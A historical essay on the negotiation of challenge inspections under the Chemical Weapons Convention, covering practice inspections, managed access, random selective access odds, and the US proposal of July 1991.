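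For declared plants, Stockton suggests that Congress could extend the rules for closely regulated industries to challenge inspections, or negotiators could change the treaty to let a state refuse an inspection that conflicted with its "legal obligations". For undeclared sites like the paint factory, Stockton suggests that a judge could issue an administrative warrant, which requires less evidence than a criminal warrant. By the time of the study, the American negotiating position would have allowed refusals on legal grounds, so the United States could turn inspectors away without breaking the treaty if a judge denied the warrant.

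An exception for American court warrants would satisfy the Constitution but somewhat weaken verification. Most well-founded requests would probably succeed under an administrative warrant, but the requesting state might have to show an American judge evidence that it preferred to keep secret. Other countries could also use the exception by citing their own legal obligations, including those whose governments controlled the courts.

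Inspectors could also cause difficulties at the edge of a site if they detained people, searched cars or pointed monitoring equipment at buildings to stop anyone from removing evidence. Stockton recommends keeping detentions as short as possible, exempting private passenger cars from searches, and using only equipment that picks up information relevant to the treaty.

The Fifth Amendment protects people from compelled self-incrimination and requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The draft treaty raised the issue of self-incrimination because it required members to criminalize violations, so an inspection without a warrant could lead to prosecution. Stockton proposes barring prosecutors from using evidence from inspections or compelled testimony. Owners who lost trade secrets could seek compensation from the government, but they could not ask a court to stop an inspection,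 because such an order might put the country in breach of the treaty. Congress addressed these questions in a 1998 law.

The Constitution was therefore a real obstacle to inspecting private sites, especially undeclared ones, but legislation could remove much of that obstacle. The Fourth Amendment did not apply to the government's own military bases and intelligence facilities, so it cannot explain why the United States would want to restrict inspections there. For those sites, the government had to decide how much secrecy it was willing to risk.

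### The review in Washington

George Bush had presented the open invitation as vice president, but by 1990 his administration, after a prolonged internal review, still had no specific position on the scope and conduct of challenge inspections that its diplomats could negotiate. American supporters of the treaty complained about this and wanted Bush to intervene. They made the complaint between his speech to the United Nations in September 1989 and the following September, probably in the spring of 1990.

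That is hard to reconcile with the ambassador's statement that the American and Soviet positions were identical. American diplomats may have agreed with their Soviet counterparts on procedures that other officials in Washington were unwilling to endorse. Agreeing that inspections should be mandatory is also easier than deciding which rooms of an intelligence headquarters an inspector may enter.

A shortage of experts made matters worse. The American delegation in Geneva was large, but only a few of its members, and few of the officials supporting them in Washington, knew enough about chemical weapons to contribute much to such a technical negotiation. The government gave its negotiators on nuclear and conventional forces far more expert help.

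The delay mattered because the Conference worked by consensus and the other delegations used the American proposal as their starting point. Bernauer records no significant progress on challenge inspections in the 1989 session. When the session ended, the rolling text still had no agreed provisions on them, only three working documents attached to a committee report. Delegates had expected to discuss a joint American-Soviet proposal in 1990. Without an American position they had little to discuss, and progress on this part of the treaty almost stopped.

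Some disputes would have taken time to resolve even if the Americans had known exactly what they wanted. The negotiators had not settled who should make the final decision if an inspected state offered an alternative to full access and the requesting state rejected it. Most Western and socialist countries wanted the inspection to go ahead as requested. China and India showed some support for leaving the decision to the inspectors, while some non-aligned countries wanted to refer it to the treaty's Executive Council.

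The United States was also holding up the talks over its own stockpile. Bush had proposed keeping 2 per cent of it until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. The draft required members to destroy all their chemical weapons within ten years, and no other country supported the exception.

By the end of 1990 the American review was moving towards restricting inspections. About four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson said in *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Harris, Carus and Meselson, 1991) that the Soviet Union, the European members of NATO and important non-aligned countries now supported inspection at any time and anywhere, with no right of refusal. Britain, which had been highly skeptical, had carried out six practice inspections at its own sensitive sites. The United States had recently begun to argue for limits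 on the right of challenge, as had China, which wanted to confine inspections to "relevant sites". Meselson was not sure that even the Chinese knew how to define them.

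## Practice inspections and the first methods of managed access

While diplomats in Geneva argued about challenge inspections, several governments tried them out on their own territory to see whether inspectors could search for chemical weapons without learning other secrets.

Britain had a particular reason to hold practice inspections, because the American delegation had doubted its 1986 proposal that a challenged state could sometimes offer an alternative to full access. Testing the idea was the obvious way to answer that doubt. Any alternative would also have to work quickly, because the proposal gave the state only ten days to demonstrate its compliance, according to Hansard (1986).

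Britain's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office held six practice inspections at government-owned sites over two years. A defence minister told Parliament that Britain had wanted to test whether it could show compliance while protecting its national security, "particularly at sensitive sites", and that no country had done practical work on challenge inspection before (Hansard, 1990). Another minister, William Waldegrave, presented interim results in Geneva in June 1989. These came from ammunition stores, and Britain planned to move on to more sensitive sites. Waldegrave admitted that nobody was yet sure how to reconcile rigorous verification with legitimate secrets, and he urged other governments to hold trials (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Ninth Plenary Meeting*, 1989).

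### Trials at ammunition depots

An ammunition depot was a sensible place to start, because a cheating state might well hide chemical shells among ordinary ones, and ordinary shells are not usually among an army's most secret equipment.

West Germany held a practice inspection at an air force depot in August 1989. The site covered about 150 hectares and had about 35 ammunition stores. The staff knew a few days ahead that an inspection was coming. The inspection team had five members, including two chemical weapons specialists, and an officer played the requesting state's observer.

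After the depot commander briefed them, the inspectors asked questions in quick succession, and the staff's reactions gave them a first idea of whether anyone was hiding something. Their escort refused to answer questions about manpower and guards because these had nothing to do with chemical weapons. At the inspectors' request, the commander closed every gate except the main one. The team toured the depot by bus and then walked around the administrative area, where it checked the medical station, workshops and scrapyard. It looked for indirect signs of chemical weapons, such as special clothing, unusual treatment of liquid waste or stunted plants.

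The inspectors entered only two of the ammunition stores. Some of the munitions there were in sealed containers, which nobody could examine without damaging the seals. After about six hours the team stopped because it did not expect to learn anything else significant.

The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) concluded that indirect signs and random checks could dispel a suspicion "with a fairly high degree of certainty" without giving away secrets. People who handle nerve agent normally need rescue equipment and strict safety habits, so the lack of these is evidence that a depot holds no chemical weapons. This evidence is weaker if a government cares little about its soldiers' safety, or if it stores binary shells, which are less dangerous to handle.

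The West German government thought that a host should have to let inspectors into a sensitive area if they had a reasonable suspicion about it, but that the host could first cover papers and maps, switch off computers and protect classified components.

France held its first trial on 6 and 7 June 1990, at an army ammunition depot that was "not particularly sensitive". According to the news chronology printed with Cooper's article, the French concluded in their seven-page *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) that further trials were necessary. Because the depot held few secrets, the French could not learn much there about protecting sensitive information during an inspection.

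Such exercises were becoming common by then. A list of the year's documents from the Conference on Disarmament (1990) includes ten reports on trial challenge inspections, from Britain, France, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union and the two German states. Some took place at chemical plants. The United States, which had first proposed challenge inspections without a right of refusal, submitted no such report, though it may have held trials without reporting them. In August 1990, American and Soviet negotiators agreed preliminarily to hold two together.

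### Preparing a secret site

The later British trials were much harder tests. One was at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, and another at a site where Britain designed and made components for them. Cooper described the methods in December 1990.

Most of the work comes before any inspectors arrive. Government officials and local staff go through the site and decide the minimum they must hide for genuine security reasons, which might be a single room or one part of a missile or aircraft. Cooper calls this minimum the "bottom line". The host may find it inconvenient to show anything else, but can do so if necessary.

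The staff then lock sensitive papers in safes, log off the computers and turn off instruments that display data. They shroud equipment whose shape would reveal too much. They must also be careful what they say to the inspectors, which Cooper thinks is the precaution people most easily overlook.

A shroud can hide a chemical weapon as well as a nuclear one. In the British weapons building, the hosts therefore shrouded only objects and areas they considered too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. Other agreements used similar tests. Greco notes that the treaty on conventional forces in Europe let a host refuse access to containers measuring less than two metres in any dimension. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the host had to show that a covered object was not a banned item, if necessary by partly uncovering, measuring or weighing it. Size is a good test for tanks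 and missiles but a poor one for chemical weapons, since an artillery shell is less than a metre long and a laboratory flask of nerve agent is much smaller.

Once the inspectors are on site, the host opens the sensitive areas gradually. At a missile store, for example, it might first let them look in from the doorway. If that does not satisfy them, it might let them walk along one wall, and later lift part of a cover. The first offer may be enough, and the host never has to give more access than the limit it has set.

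In the early British trials this bargaining went badly. The inspectors resented having to negotiate each step of access, especially when they finally got into a building and found it empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more access, since an honest host protecting a nuclear secret behaved much as a guilty one would.

Cooper advised hosts to cooperate from the beginning and grant reasonable requests without fuss, partly because satisfied inspectors leave sooner and so have less time to notice things. But John Walker of the Foreign Office later told a workshop that inspectors also grew suspicious when the staff seemed too helpful, because they felt that someone was leading them (proceedings in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Tucker, 2002).

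### Random selective access

The British devised random selective access to avoid these arguments. The host decides how much of a sensitive area the inspectors may enter, and the inspectors choose which parts.

At the air force station, the sensitive area was a group of storage bunkers with obviously heavy security. The hosts offered to let the inspectors enter 20 per cent of the bunkers and choose which ones. That was too few for the inspectors to work out how many weapons the station held or could hold, but the hosts could not have known which bunkers to clear out beforehand.

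Some of the bunkers the inspectors picked did contain nuclear weapons. The team had to wait while staff masked the features it was not supposed to see, and everyone who went in or out was checked to make sure nobody removed anything. The inspectors did not yet have portable instruments that could examine a weapon without opening it, so they could not independently confirm that the covered payloads were not chemical. Cooper thought the equipment that became available later would have made this fairly simple.

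The second site had one especially sensitive building. The hosts divided it into about forty zones, which did not always follow the walls between rooms, and told the inspectors that they could enter up to eight of them, or 20 per cent. The hosts shrouded equipment in each zone. In some very sensitive zones they drew sub-zones and offered the inspectors access to a percentage of those. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but the team still could not work out what the building was for, or what materials it handled and in what quantities.

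Greco counts four trials in which Britain used the system at military sites. Britain concluded from them that inspectors could effectively check even places where it stored nuclear weapons.

### The chance of missing hidden weapons

Cooper was confident that the method would expose a cheat. He wrote that the free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes precluded" the presence of chemical weapons items in any of them, a somewhat stronger claim than the arithmetic supports.

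Suppose inspectors enter 8 of the 40 zones, chosen at random, and always recognise chemical weapons in any zone they enter. If all the weapons are in one zone, the inspectors miss them when that zone is among the 32 they do not enter. The chance of this is 32/40, or 80 per cent.

If the weapons are in four zones, inspectors miss them all only if all four zones are closed. The chance that the first is closed is 32/40. If it is, 31 of the remaining 39 zones are closed, so the chance for the second is 31/39, and so on. The chance of missing everything is therefore 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37, or about 39 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

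| Zones containing chemical weapons, out of 40 | Chance that inspectors miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 12 | 4% |

Random selective access is therefore much better at finding a large stock spread through a building than a small one in a corner. This is a serious weakness because the host draws the zones, so a cheating government could put everything in one zone and be fairly confident of getting through the inspection. Dividing the building into more zones would not change the odds if the inspectors could still enter only 20 per cent of them. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding weapons in a single zone, they would have to enter 36 of the 40, which would leave the host with few secrets.

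Sub-zones make the odds worse. Cooper does not give the percentage of sub-zones that the hosts offered, but if it was also 20 per cent, the inspectors would have only a 4 per cent chance of finding something hidden in a single sub-zone.

At the air force station, the inspectors would likewise have missed a single bunker containing chemical weapons 80 per cent of the time, however many bunkers there were, and one bunker can hold many shells. The West German team entered two of about 35 stores. If it had chosen them only at random, it would have missed a single store containing chemical weapons about 94 per cent of the time, which is why the indirect signs mattered so much in that inspection.

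A clean result in the weapons building should therefore reduce suspicion of a small hidden stock only a little. Someone who began with a 50 per cent estimate of guilt, and assumed that any hidden weapons would be in one zone, should still put the chance of guilt at about 44 per cent afterwards. If the weapons would have needed eight zones, the figure falls to about 12 per cent.

Inspectors with good information can do better than this. If a defector has told them that the weapons are in the north-east corner, they can choose the zones there. Without any clue, they can still guarantee a one-in-five chance by choosing at random, however well the host has hidden the weapons.

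Cooper's claim is easier to defend as a point about deterrence. A government deciding whether to hide nerve gas shells in a weapons building does not know which zones inspectors would choose. It would face at least a 20 per cent chance of exposure in an inspection, and exposure could harm it far more than the shells would help it. Many governments would not take that risk. After three inspections with a fresh choice each time, the chance of escaping every time would fall to about half.

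A one-in-five chance may not deter a government that believes its survival depends on chemical weapons. Such a government is also unlikely to face three inspections of the same building, since a challenge was supposed to be a last resort. A guilty host might claim a safety problem if the inspectors chose the zone it wanted to hide. The claim would look bad, but it would not give the inspectors proof.

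A cheating state could also keep its weapons somewhere else. A heavily guarded bunker attracts attention, and the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, expect a state hiding nuclear stocks to choose a building that gives few signs of its contents. No method of sampling the rooms in a building can help if nobody suspects the building.

### Honest hosts and friendly inspectors

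The British and West German trials were also limited because the hosts had no chemical weapons to hide. The trials could show whether a host could protect its secrets during an inspection, but not whether inspectors would detect cheating. To test detection, a host would have had to hide mock weapons and do its best to deceive the inspectors. Neither Cooper nor the West German government describes such an exercise.

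The evidence that secrets survived is better, but it comes from national exercises whose inspectors were not working for a rival power. In a real inspection, the requesting state would send its own observer and could compare what the observer saw with years of satellite pictures and agents' reports. Soviet intelligence might learn something from a glimpse of a shrouded object that meant nothing to the British team.

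Britain later held two practice inspections jointly with Germany. CBW Events' document catalogue, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists a February 1991 report on them and a June report on inspections at civil chemical plants. But Germany was an ally and had little reason to exploit whatever it learned.

Poland's trial at two Soviet depots on its territory on 17 and 18 April 1991 was closer to a real challenge inspection, because Poland chose the sites and inspected another government's forces. Both delegations described the trial in Geneva that August, in speeches printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and First Plenary Meeting* (1991). They wanted to confirm, at least in Poland, the Soviet Union's declaration that it kept no chemical weapons abroad. They also wanted to test the draft treaty's procedures and train inspectors.

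The first site was the central artillery depot of the Soviet troops in Poland. Poland submitted its request 16 hours before the inspectors reached the point of entry, and the Soviet side let them into the depot within two hours of their arrival. They therefore gained access at most 18 hours after the request, compared with the 48 hours' notice in the American draft of 1984. The second site was a depot for equipment that protected troops against chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, where the inspectors gave 15 hours' notice of their arrival. They examined all of the second depot but only part of the first.

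The Soviet side did not refuse any request for access, and the Poles saw all the documents they asked for. The Poles found no chemical weapons or traces of them.

The trial showed that short notice was practical, at least at these depots. It also showed how much Soviet practice had changed since the 1950s, when Soviet leaders treated inspection as spying. But the Soviet Union wanted the inspectors to confirm its declaration, and the two countries had agreed on the procedures beforehand. The depots were also much less sensitive than a nuclear weapons plant, so the hosts could risk opening everything. The Soviet delegate warned that the results did not "claim to be regarded as universal".

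The Polish delegate concluded that requests should explain the suspicion as clearly as possible, so that the inspectorate could send people with the right skills and equipment. Some governments would not have liked this, because a state whose suspicion came from a secret source might prefer to explain as little as possible.

Later trials did not remove all these limits. Tucker lists Brazil, Britain, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States among the countries that had held trials by 2002, but all these exercises used teams of only about ten people. A large military base or chemical complex might need many more. The 2002 workshop assumed a team of 30 for a fictional chemical complex of about 700 acres.

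### From practice to the draft treaty

As Walker told the workshop, the British government nevertheless concluded from its own trials that no building is so sensitive that "some form of access cannot be provided", as long as the access is limited and the staff prepare carefully. This was an argument against exempting whole categories of secret sites from inspection. The claim is modest, however, because some access is not always enough to settle a suspicion. Where inspectors can enter only a few zones of a building, the host may have to offer other evidence, such as records or instrument measurements.

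By then, negotiators had begun to call this general approach managed access. Greco explains that they developed it, along with the idea of alternative measures, to overcome resistance to mandatory inspections by giving the inspected state some say in how an inspection would go. By November 1991 the concept was in the rolling text's provisions for inspections on request. The draft annex on confidentiality also let a state take its own steps to protect secrets, provided it still demonstrated compliance. The final treaty turned managed access into detailed obligations. Britain later tried managed access for nuclear disarmament too, in a June 2009 exercise in Norway that Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described in a joint report.

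Britain's trials were directly relevant to the American worry about secret military sites, since two took place at sites where Britain kept or built its own nuclear weapons. The trials did not quickly break the deadlock. On 31 January 1991, six months after Britain submitted its full analysis, the *Guardian* ran the headline "CW talks likely to stay deadlocked".

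## The American proposal of July 1991

On 13 May 1991 President Bush dropped two demands that had held up the chemical weapons talks. In *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush 1991), he promised that once the treaty took effect the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, even in reply to a chemical attack. He also unconditionally committed the country to destroying all its stocks within ten years.

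Until then Washington had wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile for the time being. The Soviet Union eventually supported this, and in June 1990 the two countries agreed that stocks of up to 500 tons could remain after eight years, according to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office. Other Western governments thought the exception would discourage early agreement. Developing countries objected that they would have to give up a significant weapon that the United States could keep.

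Bush said the Gulf war had strengthened his conviction that chemical weapons must be banned everywhere. A Chinese analyst, Li Qinggong, attributed the change to "pressure at home and abroad" in a magazine article translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Arms Control* (1991). Both explanations may be right. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* pointed out that the United States was partly removing obstacles it had created.

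Bush also wanted the Conference on Disarmament to set a target date and, if necessary, to sit continuously until it finished. His statement names no date, but Covington reports that he wanted the main disputes resolved by the end of 1991 and the treaty completed by mid-1992. The Conference went along, changing its chemical weapons committee's mandate to aim for a treaty in 1992 and agreeing in late August to work almost without a break.

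Bush wrote only one sentence about inspection, stating that the United States would propose "new and effective verification measures" for sites suspected of making or storing chemical weapons. Elisa Harris, a chemical weapons specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Monitor that challenge inspection was now the main unresolved issue.

Bush did not mention that American policy on challenge inspections had already changed. GAO traces the change to a policy review in August 1990, which concluded that these inspections should be limited near certain installations for national security reasons. American diplomats raised the idea informally with other delegations, who said it would create loopholes. The United States never formally presented it to the whole Conference. In March 1991, two months before Bush promised new measures, the administration outlined a revised version. Inspectors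 would always get inside an agreed boundary, but the inspected state would decide how much they saw there.

### The paper of 15 July

The United States submitted its proposal to the chemical weapons committee on 15 July as working paper CD/CW/WP.352, co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia. It was written as treaty language and titled "Recommended text for Article IX — Challenge Inspection", according to CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), a chronology of anniversaries. The full Conference was in recess at the time, and the United States held its presidency, according to the annual report of the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Diplomats in Geneva called the paper the "Gang of Four" plan.

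Covington gives the main inside account of the proposal. His article dates from around the end of 1991, since it refers to "whatever remains of the Soviet Union". He was writing for soldiers whose installations might one day be inspected. He defended the plan but openly acknowledged that its sponsors had purposely weighted it towards protecting the inspected state.

A state requesting a challenge inspection would have to name the suspected violation and its location, describe the location in detail, and propose a boundary around it. This requested perimeter could enclose any number of buildings, but a state could not ask for a general search of a country's air bases.

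The inspectors and the inspected state might first agree on a provisional perimeter, starting from the requested one. They would then negotiate the final perimeter, inside which the inspection would take place, and an inspection plan that strictly limited where the inspectors could go. Covington says this could take up to six and a half days, while GAO puts the longest wait before access at 168 hours, or seven days. Covington's figure probably covers only the negotiations.

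If the two sides could not agree, the inspected state decided. The final perimeter required its approval, and in Covington's words it had the "final say" on what inspectors would inspect. It could restrict or deny access to an area or building. GAO describes the inspectors as having guaranteed access inside the final perimeter, but the guarantee meant little because the inspected state controlled both the perimeter and access within it.

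In return, the inspected state had to satisfy the inspectors' concerns by other means wherever it kept them out. It might show them records or let them watch a building from outside. This duty made the proposal more than a plain right of refusal. Its weakness was that nobody, as far as Covington describes, had the power to rule a substitute inadequate. The inspectors could presumably report that they were not satisfied, and other governments could draw their own conclusions, but the inspectors would still have no access.

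Covington wrote that a challenge could still be directed "anywhere at any time", at military and civilian sites, declared or not. He added that the plan preserved "some right of refusal", which the old slogan had ruled out. The new proposal had wider coverage than the 1984 draft, which had let states refuse inspections of purely private property.

| | Strict procedure in the 1984 draft | Proposal of July 1991 |
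|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Sites that a government owned or controlled; from 1986, its suppliers too | Any site, military or civilian |
| Longest wait for access | 48 hours | About seven days |
| Main protection against abuse | A five-member panel had to approve the request | The inspected state controlled the perimeter and the access |
| Access inside the site | Unimpeded | Whatever the inspected state allowed, with other evidence where it denied access |

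Like Britain's paper of February 1984, the proposal allowed a long delay and a conditional refusal, but Britain had attached consequences to refusal and meant it for exceptional cases.

### An honest host and a guilty one

If a foreign government had claimed that the Nevada hangar with the secret aircraft held nerve gas bombs, inspectors could have entered it under the 1984 terms two days after receiving approval. Under the 1991 terms, American officials could have spent most of a week negotiating a different boundary and a list of buildings, and used that time to cover the aircraft or fly it elsewhere. If they still did not want anyone in the hangar, they could have offered its maintenance records and a view of the building from the runway.

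Covington expected base commanders to take part directly in the perimeter talks and probably to join the escort team afterwards. The treaty would require them to show that nothing forbidden was going on without neglecting their ordinary duty to protect their unit's secrets. He advised them to know in advance what they could safely show and to "hold the line" there. The hosts in the British practice inspections had set a similar limit, but they had learned to be generous early on.

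A government that had nerve gas bombs in a hangar would have had the same week and the same rights as one that had none. Covington accepted that staff might hide sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons or remove it from the site, but a lorry carrying radar parts out of a base looks much like one carrying shells.

The additional five days would have helped a cheat hide a production plant more than a few hundred shells. Soldiers can load that many shells onto lorries in an afternoon, so 48 hours' notice was already enough to move them. Disguising a plant takes longer, because someone has to drain the pipes, scrub the reactors and perhaps install equipment to support a cover story, so having seven days instead of two could be decisive.

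It also depends on what inspectors could do while they waited. Inspectors held at an airport could not stop a guilty government from emptying the site. If they could watch the exits and search vehicles from the first day, the government would have to destroy its weapons on the spot or hope to keep the inspectors out of the right building. Covington lists the inspectors' activities at the provisional perimeter among the points still open, along with the number of challenges a state might face in a given period, the time inspectors could spend inside, the team's make-up and authority, and the method for screening out frivolous requests.

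### The stealth explanation

For years officials had spoken of national security in general terms. In the summer of 1991 unnamed Defense Department sources gave reporters an example, which CBW Events records with its press references. They were worried about stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. *Newsweek* reported that the aircraft were made from a graphite cloth treated with special hardening chemicals. An inspector who took air samples in the factory might collect enough vapour for a laboratory to work out the recipe.

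The aircraft example is better than most because it shows how the search for chemical weapons could itself expose an unrelated secret. Shrouding the aircraft would not hide any chemicals it gave off into the air. But the example is a poor argument for the July paper's specific terms. Limiting inspectors' instruments to testing for known chemical weapons agents and their ingredients would have dealt with most of the problem, without a week's delay or a right to close buildings. Those broader powers make more sense if officials were worried about many programmes at once, including some they were not prepared to describe to *Newsweek*.

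Congress may also have influenced the proposal. A diplomat in Geneva told the *New York Times* that the senators who voted billions for secret programmes wanted to be sure those programmes were protected. The Senate would also have to approve the treaty.

The chemical industry's views and constitutional concerns explain less of the American retreat. Representatives of the Chemical Manufacturers Association told GAO that they did not oppose challenge inspections. GAO also cites a November 1990 study for the Department of Energy that concluded the Fourth Amendment did not apply to searches by foreign governments or international organisations. Stockton's later study for the Pentagon took the opposite view. So when the administration settled its new position in March 1991, its departments had at least one legal opinion that the old position was constitutional.

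### Reactions in Geneva

According to Covington, France and Germany were the most vocal critics and wanted more intrusive inspections. France drafted amendments to strengthen the text and circulated them informally. CBW Events, relying on the *New York Times*, reports that the amendments had wide support, including from the other Western delegations and the Soviet Union. If that is right, some of the paper's own co-sponsors may have supported them.

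Covington was surprised that China and the non-aligned countries supported the American paper. China's support should not have been very surprising, since the paper gave it much of the protection it had long wanted, and the Americans could take the blame.

The non-aligned support looks more qualified in the record of the Conference on Disarmament for 8 August, when several delegations discussed the paper in public. Egypt's ambassador, Nabil Elaraby, praised Bush's May statement for taking "two stumbling-blocks out of our way". He wanted the inspected state to be able to protect its military and industrial secrets and inspectors to work in the least intrusive way, but he also wanted timely inspections and clear procedures to make sure the state complied. He thought the most revolutionary part of the draft treaty was that states would accept in advance that inspectors could come to any site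 at any time. The American paper formally kept that commitment but weakened it in practice.

Argentina's ambassador, Roberto García Moritán, welcomed the paper but objected to one of its main features, the delay in giving inspectors access. He argued that access should be rapid, "not to say immediate", because otherwise a challenge would turn into a "phased warning", and that any delay, at the start or later, contradicted the whole idea of a challenge. He also insisted that access should mainly mean physical access, and that the treaty should spell out any alternatives in detail so that they did not defeat the purpose.

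García Moritán had some practical grounds for this, because Argentina had taken part in a multinational practice inspection at a German air base in May. He reported that the inspection was highly intrusive but could be made compatible with military secrecy if the hosts adapted managed access to the site. The exercise had also revealed many problems, including the role of observers, the sealing of the site and the inspectors' communications, but he was still not persuaded that a host needed a week.

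Poland called the paper "a good basis for further work". Its delegate did not compare the paper's proposed wait of up to 168 hours with the 18 hours that Poland's own trial at a Soviet depot had needed. He may have cared more about getting a treaty by 1992 than about the opening terms, which other countries were already trying to change.

The proposal gave even its critics an American text to amend, and the Soviet and Egyptian delegates both remarked that work on the subject had picked up.

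### Careful answers in London

Britain wanted access within 48 hours, but it put its name to a paper that allowed seven days.

Ten days later an MP asked whether the government still supported challenge inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, neither repeated nor disowned that phrase. He replied that the government continued to believe that "a system of intrusive challenge inspections" would be essential to an effective treaty (Hansard, 1991).

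Asked for a copy of the paper, Hogg described it as "the US proposals", which Britain, Japan and Australia had co-sponsored. Asked whether other Western countries had complained, he replied that there had been no formal representations, which did not rule out informal ones. He said that all the Western delegations had consulted closely before the United States submitted the text.

These answers suggest that Britain was somewhat uncomfortable with the paper, but Hogg did not tell Parliament why Britain had signed it. GAO considered the American plan similar in concept to the British one, but with a major difference in timing. British ministers may have decided that committing the Americans to managed access on poor terms, and improving the terms later, was better than having no American position at all. They may also have found it awkward to oppose their closest ally in public.

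### Press and experts

American newspapers mostly treated the paper as a retreat. The *New York Times* reported on 14 August that it reversed the earlier insistence on open and immediate inspections, according to a summary in the Deseret News' *U.S. eases treaty demand for open and immediate chemical arms inspections*. The *Times* attributed the change to fears that other countries would use the treaty to pry into American military secrets. According to the summary, the proposal also barred inspections at some sites, which goes further than Covington's account. An inspection could be requested at any site, but the inspected state could deny access to parts of the site, which for the most secret places might have had much the same effect as a ban.

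Many American commentators sympathised with the wish to protect military technology but thought the loopholes too large. Some critics argued that the loopholes would also make much of the routine inspection system worthless. Inspectors would still count chemicals at declared plants, but a government could make its weapons elsewhere and have a good chance of hiding them from a challenge inspection.

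Martin Lancaster, a congressman who observed the negotiations, estimated that the proposal would reduce the treaty's verifiability to "no better than 10 or 15 percent". It is unclear what the percentage refers to. The chance of catching a violation depends on what the violator has hidden, how good the tip is and how the inspected state behaves, so no single figure applies to every case. The remark is useful mainly as evidence that a well-informed supporter of the treaty thought the damage was severe.

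William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and Harris made a more telling criticism in the *Washington Post*. They wrote that the United States had not yet held a practice challenge inspection with managed access at any of its "black" sites, whose existence or purpose is secret. In the view of CBW Events, they had good authority for this. If so, the administration had not tried a faster and fuller inspection at the kind of site it was most worried about before deciding that one would expose its secrets. Britain had tried one at a nuclear weapons building and reached the opposite conclusion. American officials could have answered that the United States had far more secret programmes than Britain, and that the British trials had used friendly inspectors. Both points are reasonable, but they are reasons to hold trials.

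### Inspectors in Iraq

When the paper appeared, the UN Security Council had already required Iraq, after the Gulf war, to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and had set up a special commission to inspect them. In an editorial on 25 July, the *New York Times* complained that Bush had backed away from similar inspections for everyone else while the UN was pressing Iraq to open all its chemical weapons sites. The newspaper said this "makes a sham" of his stated determination to stop such weapons from spreading.

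Iraq's example suggested that a government could use the time before an inspection to remove evidence. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons and said that its laboratory at Salman Pak tested food and drink. When inspectors arrived in early August, the Iraqis admitted to work related to biological weapons but said that it had stopped the previous autumn. The team learned that the site had once had a chamber for testing airborne toxins, whose crushed remains were on a rubbish dump outside Baghdad. A 150-litre fermenter had also been removed. *Iraqi CBW Armament and the UN Special Commission*, which the editors of a specialist bulletin published in September 1991, reports that the inspectors concluded that Iraqi leaders had ordered the removal of all evidence that could show how large and how advanced the programme was.

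The Iraqis had months to do this, whereas under the July paper they would have had a week. They still did not hide everything. The inspectors found a cold store built for microbes, and the Iraqis handed over a collection of dangerous bacteria. The episode partly supports both sides. The Iraqis used the delay to destroy evidence that the inspectors wanted, but the inspectors still learned a good deal by walking around the site and questioning the staff. Physical access therefore seems at least as important as speed, and the July paper was weak on both.

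Iraq was more cooperative on chemical weapons. Its first declaration, in April, was incomplete, but it sent a longer list in May after the commission objected. The first chemical inspection team, at the main production site near Samarra, found no significant conflict with what Iraq had declared there. The worst confrontations concerned nuclear weapons. By late September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Rapidly Building Sense of Crisis* (1991), Iraqi forces had detained inspectors and seized documents from them at gunpoint, and the Pentagon was announcing that it would send Patriot missiles. Bush had by then threatened to use force to make Iraq comply, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*.

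The charge of hypocrisy is understandable but not entirely fair. Iraq had invaded a neighbour, lost a war and come under Security Council orders, whereas the chemical treaty would apply to countries that had joined voluntarily and done nothing wrong. García Moritán thought the Iraqi inspections held important lessons, but he also warned against taking the analogy too far.

The same administration that wanted a week's delay at its own bases was ready to bomb Iraq for obstructing inspectors for a few days. It evidently thought that intrusive inspection worked well enough to be worth fighting for, but disliked being inspected itself. The inspections in Iraq gave no one the right to inspect American bases in return.

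### A reversal, with new detail

Covington's claim that the July paper was consistent with earlier policy is hard to reconcile with GAO's findings. GAO reported that the administration "changed its position" after the review of August 1990. It had interviewed officials in several departments and had no policy of its own to defend. Spring (1992), in *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, wrote that the administration had admitted in 1991 that anytime-anywhere inspection was unrealistic. Spring was a conservative analyst who opposed the treaty altogether, so the admission suited his argument, and he does not quote it.

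Covington's view has some merit. In 1984, neither Reagan's directive nor Bush's speech explained how to draw a site's boundary or who would decide which rooms inspectors could enter. The perimeter talks and the inspection plan were the first detailed American answers to these questions, so there was no earlier policy on them to reverse.

However, it did have one on two points, the 48-hour limit and the American view in 1987 that an inspection should go ahead with full access if the two states could not agree on an alternative. The July paper reversed that 1987 position by letting the inspected state get its way when the two could not agree.

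The reversal matters more than the new detail, because perimeters and inspection plans can serve a strict system or a lenient one, depending on who makes the final decision. The July paper left that decision to the inspected state, which amounted to the limited right of refusal that, according to Greco, Washington was coming to favour.

The proposal may also have been an opening bid. Covington thought the United States might have to compromise on intrusiveness, and that the final treaty could still be the most intrusive arms control agreement ever negotiated. But he wrote this after months of criticism, so it is weak evidence of what officials expected in July.

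The bargaining had started by then. On 11 October the chairman of the chemical weapons committee issued *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991). The paper set out the results of consultations open to every delegation, as a basis for further drafting.

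## The compromise in the final treaty, 1992–1993

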